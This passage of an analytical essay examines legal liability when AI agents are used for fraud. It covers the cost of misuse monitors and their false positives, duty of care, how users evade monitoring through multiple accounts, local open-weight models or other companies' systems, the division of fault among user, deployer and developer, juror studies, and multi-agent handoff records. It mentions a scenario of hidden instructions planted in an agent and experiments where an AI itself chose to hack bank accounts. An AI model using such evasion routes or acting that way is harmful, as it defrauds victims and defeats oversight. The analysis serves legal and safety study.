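Reducing false positives saves far more money than improving detection. If the monitor in the middle row caught all 100 harmful accounts, it would raise ten more alerts, and the cost of finding each account would fall slightly, to about $2,020. But a stricter threshold, which reduces false positives, usually misses more harmful accounts. A monitor that reached the 0.01 percent rate by catching only 30 of them would cost $87 for each one found, but would leave 70 undetected instead of ten.

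Published accuracy figures can mislead for the same reason. When Isak and Dressman's session-level monitor flagged something, it was right 96.2 percent of the time on a test set they had deliberately balanced. It would be right much less often on a service where one account in 10,000 is harmful.

### When a careful company would act on an alert

A court could apply the *Carroll Towing* formula, B < P × L, to a single alert in the middle row. B is the $20 review, P is the 0.9 percent chance that the alert is right, and L is the loss that a review would prevent. The review is worth its cost if L exceeds about $2,240.

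In the condolence-letter case, stopping the later letters could have saved up to $540,000. With a 0.9 percent chance that an alert is genuine, a $20 review has an expected saving of up to about $4,800. If the deployer owed the victims a duty of care, it could not excuse leaving an alert unread because 99 percent of its alerts are false. If a million customers each pay $40 a month, reviewing every alert would cost about 0.5 percent of a month's revenue.

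But a $20 review might not be enough in variant A, because the reviewer would have to call recipients and a lender to discover the lie. If that fuller investigation cost $300 and the deployer did it for every alert, each harmful account would cost about $33,600 to find. That is still far below $540,000, but many harmful accounts would cause much smaller losses. A careful deployer would probably read every flagged log and call only when something looked odd.

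Automatic suspension is much harder to justify. If it costs each honest customer an average of $500 in lost work, suspending 9,999 of them would cost about $5 million, or $55,550 for each harmful account caught, on top of the cost of the reviews. The formula counts that loss even though customers bear it, not the deployer. A company can therefore be obliged to review an account because of an alert that would not justify suspending it.

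Failing to build a monitor is a separate accusation from failing to read its alerts, and it costs the deployer more to avoid. A monitor that rereads the whole history at every step quickly becomes expensive. For sixty messages of equal length, it reads the equivalent of 1,830 messages instead of 60. If reading each account's history cost 50 cents, a million accounts would cost $500,000, raising the total cost per harmful account found from $2,240 to about $7,800. That cost could still be reasonable for an agent that contacts strangers in bulk, but hardly for one that only summarises its owner's documents.

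### What one alert proves

When only 0.9 percent of alerts are right, an alert cannot by itself give anyone knowledge of a fraud. It doesn't establish willful blindness either, because that requires a belief that the fraud is highly probable. Even in the bottom row of the table, where 47 percent of alerts are right, an employee who knew the monitor's record would have reason to think the customer was slightly more likely to be honest than not.

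Further evidence can quickly raise the chance that a flagged account is fraudulent. Suppose a fraudulent account is fifty times as likely as an honest one to draw a complaint from a stranger. In the middle row, one complaint after the alert raises the chance of fraud from 0.9 percent to about 31 percent, and a second, independent complaint raises it to about 96 percent. An analyst who has read both complaints and understands their significance is close to actual knowledge, while one who has seen only the alert is far from it.

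A lawyer on either side would therefore want the monitor's track record as well as the alert. If the deployer's figures showed that nine in ten alerts of this type had correctly identified fraud, an employee who knew those figures could not plausibly dismiss the alert as a false alarm.

### Other accounts, other companies and private machines

A user can have several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that groups similar activity from different accounts and sends the most suspicious groups to an AI model for review. They tested it on simulated cyberattacks mixed into ordinary traffic.

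| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

At the higher traffic level, both monitors could catch about 85 percent of the attacks, but to do so the standard monitor had to flag 9.01 percent of harmless conversations and the new one 4.30 percent. The new monitor added almost no delay for about 99 percent of requests. These gains are useful, but Brown and colleagues found that the new monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows. Harmful activity would be far rarer in the example of a million accounts than in either test.

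Companies can also try to link accounts that share a payment card or device, as Isak and Dressman suggest, but this can wrongly group members of a family or staff in an office. A single account can also contain the work of several people. Anthropic describes criminals who used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A monitor might correctly flag such an account even though its owner knew nothing about the attacks, as in variant C.

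No company can see what its customers do on a competitor's system. If the user in the condolence-letter case had the list compiled elsewhere, the deployer's log would show only a business sending letters. Companies can warn one another about misuse they have recognised, and Anthropic shares some of its findings with authorities and industry partners. But warnings don't help when each company's share of the work looks too ordinary to report. Pooling all customers' logs would solve this, but it would create a much larger privacy problem.

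Finally, monitoring is limited when a model runs on the user's own machine. Some developers publish their models' weights, and Pramod and colleagues ran one such model, Gemma 4, on a single graphics processor. A fraudster who did the same would have no separate deployer, and the developer would receive no traffic. Investigators would have to rely on the user's computer and on records from banks, telephone companies and the mailbox provider.

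A deployer might therefore argue that its failure to monitor made no difference, because a user whose account it closed would have finished the work on a private machine. A court could accept this argument in part. If half of such users would have caused the same loss anyway, the expected saving from stopping the later letters would fall from $540,000 to $270,000, which would still easily justify opening the alert.

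## Dividing responsibility among user, deployer and developer

If a court holds more than one party liable for the condolence-letter fraud, it has to decide how much each pays. The decision matters most if the user has spent the $1.2 million, because someone else, possibly the victims, then bears the user's share.

### The likely result for each party

The table shows the likely results under American law, assuming that nobody at either company knew about the fraud.

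| Variant and party | Criminal result | Civil result | Fact that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: user | Guilty of fraud | Liable for the whole loss | The plan to lie began only partway through |
| A: deployer | Not guilty | Possible negligence claim, mainly for losses after day 18 | An employee confirms the fraud and keeps the agent working |
| A: developer | Not guilty | Probably not liable, since the letters show no defect | It ran the agent itself and ignored an alert |
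| B: user | Not guilty if they believed the script | Generally has to return the money | Several widows had told them there was no loan |
| B: deployer | Not guilty | Possible claim for having no check on statements about debts | An employee read the script and realised it was false |
| B: developer | Not guilty | Possible design claim | The false statement came from something the user typed |
| C: account holder | Not guilty | Probably not liable | They noticed the scheme and let it continue |
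| C: outsider | Guilty of fraud | Liable for the whole loss, if anyone can find them | Someone else planted the instructions and made the calls |
| C: deployer | Not guilty | Possible claim for leaving the agent open to hidden instructions | It had taken every reasonable precaution |
| C: developer | Not guilty | Possible design claim | No available design would have stopped the attack |

Negligence and product liability seldom cover purely financial loss, which is an obstacle to every possible claim against the companies. The following figures apply if the victims have overcome this obstacle and won against both companies.

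### When the user cannot pay

Under several liability, each defendant pays only the share of the loss that matches its share of the fault. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole loss from any one liable defendant, and the defendants must then divide it among themselves. The victim recovers the same amount under both rules if every defendant can pay.

Suppose the user in variant A is insolvent. For the $300,000 lost before the alert, a jury assigns 90 percent of the fault to the user and 10 percent to the developer. For the $900,000 lost afterwards, it assigns 60 percent to the user, 30 percent to the deployer and 10 percent to the developer. These shares are assumptions chosen only to show the arithmetic. The developer's 10 percent depends on a defect that would be hard to prove in variant A.

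| Loss | User's share | Deployer's share | Developer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 before the alert | $270,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| $900,000 after the alert | $540,000 | $270,000 | $90,000 |
| Total | $810,000 | $270,000 | $120,000 |

Under several liability, the companies pay only the last two totals, so the victims recover $390,000 and lose the user's $810,000.

Under joint and several liability, the victims recover everything. The developer pays all of the first $300,000 because it is the only solvent party liable for it. The two companies split the other $900,000 in proportion to their fault, three to one, so the deployer pays $675,000 and the developer $225,000, which brings the developer's total to $525,000. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) find in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* that American law usually divides an insolvent party's share this way. In one of their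 examples, a California court raised two remaining defendants' shares from 10 and 40 percent to 20 and 80 percent.

Joint liability is hard on the developer, which pays more than four times its share although it never saw the alert. But under several liability, forty people with no fault bear two-thirds of the loss. The case for joint liability is strongest against the deployer, which could have acted on a warning. It is weakest for the first $300,000, where a party with a tenth of the fault pays for everyone.

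### How the states differ

Many states limit joint liability for defendants with a small share of the fault. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a law firm's survey updated in June 2026, lists seven states with full joint and several liability, 14 with several liability only, and 29 with a rule in between.

Texas is one of the 29. Its *Civil Practice and Remedies Code* normally makes a defendant jointly liable only if its share of the responsibility is greater than 50 percent. Both companies' shares are well below that, so the victims would recover $390,000, as they would under several liability. Texas makes an exception for a defendant who joins another person in certain serious crimes, including felony theft, with the specific intent to do harm. That would cover a friend who helped the user plan the fraud, but not a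 company that merely overlooked an alert.

The Texas code also lets a jury assign fault to someone who is not in court, including an unknown criminal, designated "Jane Doe" or "John Doe". In variant C, a jury might assign 80 percent of the fault to the outsider, 15 percent to the deployer and 5 percent to the developer. The victims would then recover only $240,000.

California is also among the 29, but it keeps joint liability for financial losses and limits defendants to their own share only for harm such as pain and suffering. The victims there could therefore recover the full $1.2 million, even though the survey puts California in the same group as Texas.

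A victim's own carelessness can also reduce or eliminate her damages. If a jury finds a widow 10 percent at fault for paying without calling her lender, most states reduce her damages for negligence by 10 percent, but a few bar her negligence claim. Four of those few (Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia) are among the seven states with full joint and several liability, so some of the states that best protect victims against an insolvent defendant are also among the harshest on victims who make a mistake.

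English law generally makes each wrongdoer liable for the whole of a loss they helped to cause, and lets a court divide the cost among them as it thinks fair.

### Failing to prevent someone else's deliberate wrong

When fault is divided by percentage, a party that carelessly failed to guard against another's crime tends to bear a smaller share the worse the crime is. Section 14 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts addresses this problem. It makes a defendant who is liable for failing to protect someone from the specific risk of a deliberate wrong jointly liable for the wrongdoer's share as well.

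Indiana's courts disagreed about this rule in a case about a murder at a motel. The jury put the victim's loss at $2.07 million and assigned 97 percent of the fault to the killer, 2 percent (or $41,400) to the motel's owner and 1 percent to the victim. The state's Court of Appeals adopted section 14, which would have made the owner liable for the killer's share as well (Indiana Courts, 2012). The victim's estate defended that rule in the Indiana Supreme Court (Indiana Courts, 2013) but lost, because the state's fault statute had replaced joint liability.

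If section 14 applied to the deployer after day 18 in a state that otherwise uses several liability, the deployer would owe its own $270,000 plus the user's $540,000. With the developer's $120,000, the victims would recover $930,000. This is a sensible middle course because the deployer pays for the risk that the alert warned about, and nobody pays the user's share of the earlier loss. But section 14 applies only if the deployer had a duty to protect the victims from fraud.

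### Contribution and indemnity

A defendant that has paid more than its share can usually claim the excess from the others through what is called contribution. If the victims collected the whole $900,000 from the deployer, the deployer could claim $225,000 from the developer. Alabama generally does not allow contribution, according to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, so a deployer there could have to pay the full $900,000 itself.

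Settlement can also change the result. In Texas, nobody can claim contribution from a party that has settled with the victims. A developer that expects joint liability therefore has a reason to settle early for a modest sum, which caps what it pays and leaves the deployer exposed to the rest.

Indemnity, which is often contractual, shifts the entire loss from one party to another. Suppose the deployer had promised to cover any claim against the developer arising from its customers' conduct. The developer could then pass its $525,000 on to the deployer, which would bear the full $1.2 million. Under Texas law, such a promise takes priority over the statutory shares. It does not bind the victims, who can still collect from the developer, and it is worthless if the deployer goes bankrupt. For the same reason, a user's promise to indemnify the deployer would not help in variant A.

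*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) argues that the companies and users involved should divide these risks by contract, once legislators and courts have made clear who is liable. Contracts work for losses that fall on the people who sign them, but less well for the widows, who sign nothing. Under several liability, the companies can negotiate over $390,000 of the loss and have no financial reason to discuss the other $810,000.

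The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers discrimination in important decisions, such as hiring, that an automated system has materially influenced. It divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault and creates no new joint liability. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, advertised, configured or otherwise provided for. The law also generally voids any contract that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination. Its future is uncertain because the Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law may override it, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

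### How people divide blame between a human and an AI

All these calculations start with percentages a jury must choose. Two sets of experiments published in 2026 suggest how jurors might think about that choice.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online experiments with British and American participants, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. Participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts after a conversation with a user, and rated each party's causal role and blame from 0 to 100. The second experiment varied who had chosen the crime, with these average ratings:

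| What happened | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to hack the accounts | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

The top row resembles variant A. The middle row is close to variant B, since the user asks only for money in both, but in variant B the user also personally tells the lie. When Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that the AI asked for money and a human chose to hack the accounts, the human's blame rose to about 94, compared with 74 for an AI that did the same. A user who reads out a false script might therefore attract more blame than the middle row suggests, although the human in the experiment knew what they were doing and the user in variant B does not.

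Another experiment added the developer. In one version, the developer had found in testing that the AI could attack banks and had released it anyway. In the other, the developer had not done the security tests. Participants rated the developer's causal role and blame about the same in both versions, although the law treats knowing about a danger very differently from failing to look for it. Adding the developer lowered the ratings for the user but hardly changed those for the AI.

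A court cannot assign fault to an AI, so it matters where jurors place the blame they would otherwise give it. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 199 American mock jurors, all with university degrees. Each judged two of four cases of careless harm and divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. They then divided it again after learning that the AI could not legally be at fault.

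About 36 percent of participants assigned the AI some fault in at least one case. In 71 of the 97 judgments that blamed the AI, part of its share moved to the victim or the user when the AI was excluded, instead of all going to the deployer. Proportional rescaling accounted for some of this, but in 26 judgments the victim or user gained more than rescaling would explain. One participant first assigned 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. With the AI excluded, the deployer's share fell to 30 percent and the victim's rose to 25. On a loss of $100,000, that change would cost the victim $15,000.

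In variant B, a juror who privately blames the agent might move its share of the fault to the user, who may have no money, or to a widow who did not check the claim. This could happen even in California, where AB 316 stops defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy.

The two studies give different impressions of how readily people blame an AI. One likely reason is that Nguyen and colleagues first taught participants a legal test for fault and made the shares add up to 100, while Carro and Lagnado asked for separate ratings. Jurors who receive careful instructions may therefore blame the AI less than the hacking experiments suggest. Neither study included a trial or discussion among jurors, or tested a long series of lawful requests.

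Nguyen and colleagues also explained the rules on joint liability and victims' fault to some participants, to see whether they would adjust their percentages to help the victim. Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed a legal threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had not learned about a threshold. One participant cut a victim's fault from 50 to 49 percent, which was enough to save the claim, and gave the same reasons as before.

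They conclude that legislators could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly liable with little risk that jurors would invent fault to make a rich company pay. Their proposal covers only unintentional harm, so it could help the victims in variant B if both the user and the deployer were careless, but not in variant A, where the user lies deliberately. The evidence on jurors is also thin. For a rule that imposes joint liability at a 51 percent share of fault, the results are consistent with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 15 percentage points in findings that favour the victim. Joint liability also doesn't help a victim who has been assigned the AI's share of the blame.

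### Chains of agents from different companies

Dividing fault becomes harder when one agent hands work to others. Srinivasan describes systems in which a coordinating agent splits a task and chooses specialist agents at runtime, often ones built by other companies. No human picks that combination, and a deployer may not know which other agents worked for its customer.

Suppose the deployer's agent in variant B asks a data company's agent for a list of widowed homeowners. The data company's agent marks each house "possible secured debt", meaning only that many homeowners have a mortgage. A marketing company's agent receives the list and writes a telephone script stating that the homeowner's late husband left a debt. Each company's log records only part of the mistake, so a victim who obtained only the marketing company's log would see a script that seemed to be based on another company's data.

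Existing law offers some help. According to Gabison and Xian, a business that carelessly chooses an agent could be liable for negligent selection, and if that agent then chooses others, the claim would be closer to negligent supervision. A deployer that let its agent hire any agent it found online would be an obvious defendant. Courts can also shift the burden of proof. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, who could not prove whose shot hit his eye. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury. But the victim had first shown that both hunters were careless, and the widows could hardly do the same without the logs.

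Product liability is harder to apply. The maker of a sound component is generally not liable for a defect in the finished product, but Srinivasan points out that this rule assumes someone chose the components in advance. A court would have to decide whether the company behind the coordinating agent had "assembled" a product from parts it never selected.

Srinivasan proposes that lawmakers require three things:

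1. **A record of every handoff.** It would show which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it.
2. **A verifiable identity for each agent.** This would connect the agent to the company that built it.
3. **A rule for dividing liability.** The options include joint and several liability, shares based on fault, or a presumption that the company that built the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise.

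The software project OpenTelemetry has already published standard formats for recording agents' actions and tool calls, and the US standards agency NIST has made agent identity a research priority. Srinivasan argues that a legal duty to use such tools is missing.

The presumption is the most promising of the three options because it would give companies a strong reason to keep good records. In the example, the company behind the coordinating agent could reduce its liability by producing the handoff that shows how "possible" came to be stated as fact. If one company built the coordinating agent and another runs it, it would make more sense to apply the presumption to the operator, because the operator can keep the log and controls which other agents the coordinating agent can use.

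Handoff records would be much less useful in variant A, where the lie never passes between agents. They would also give more companies copies of private information about the widows. And lawmakers would need to set one minimum retention period for every company, because even one company deleting its records early would leave a gap in the records.
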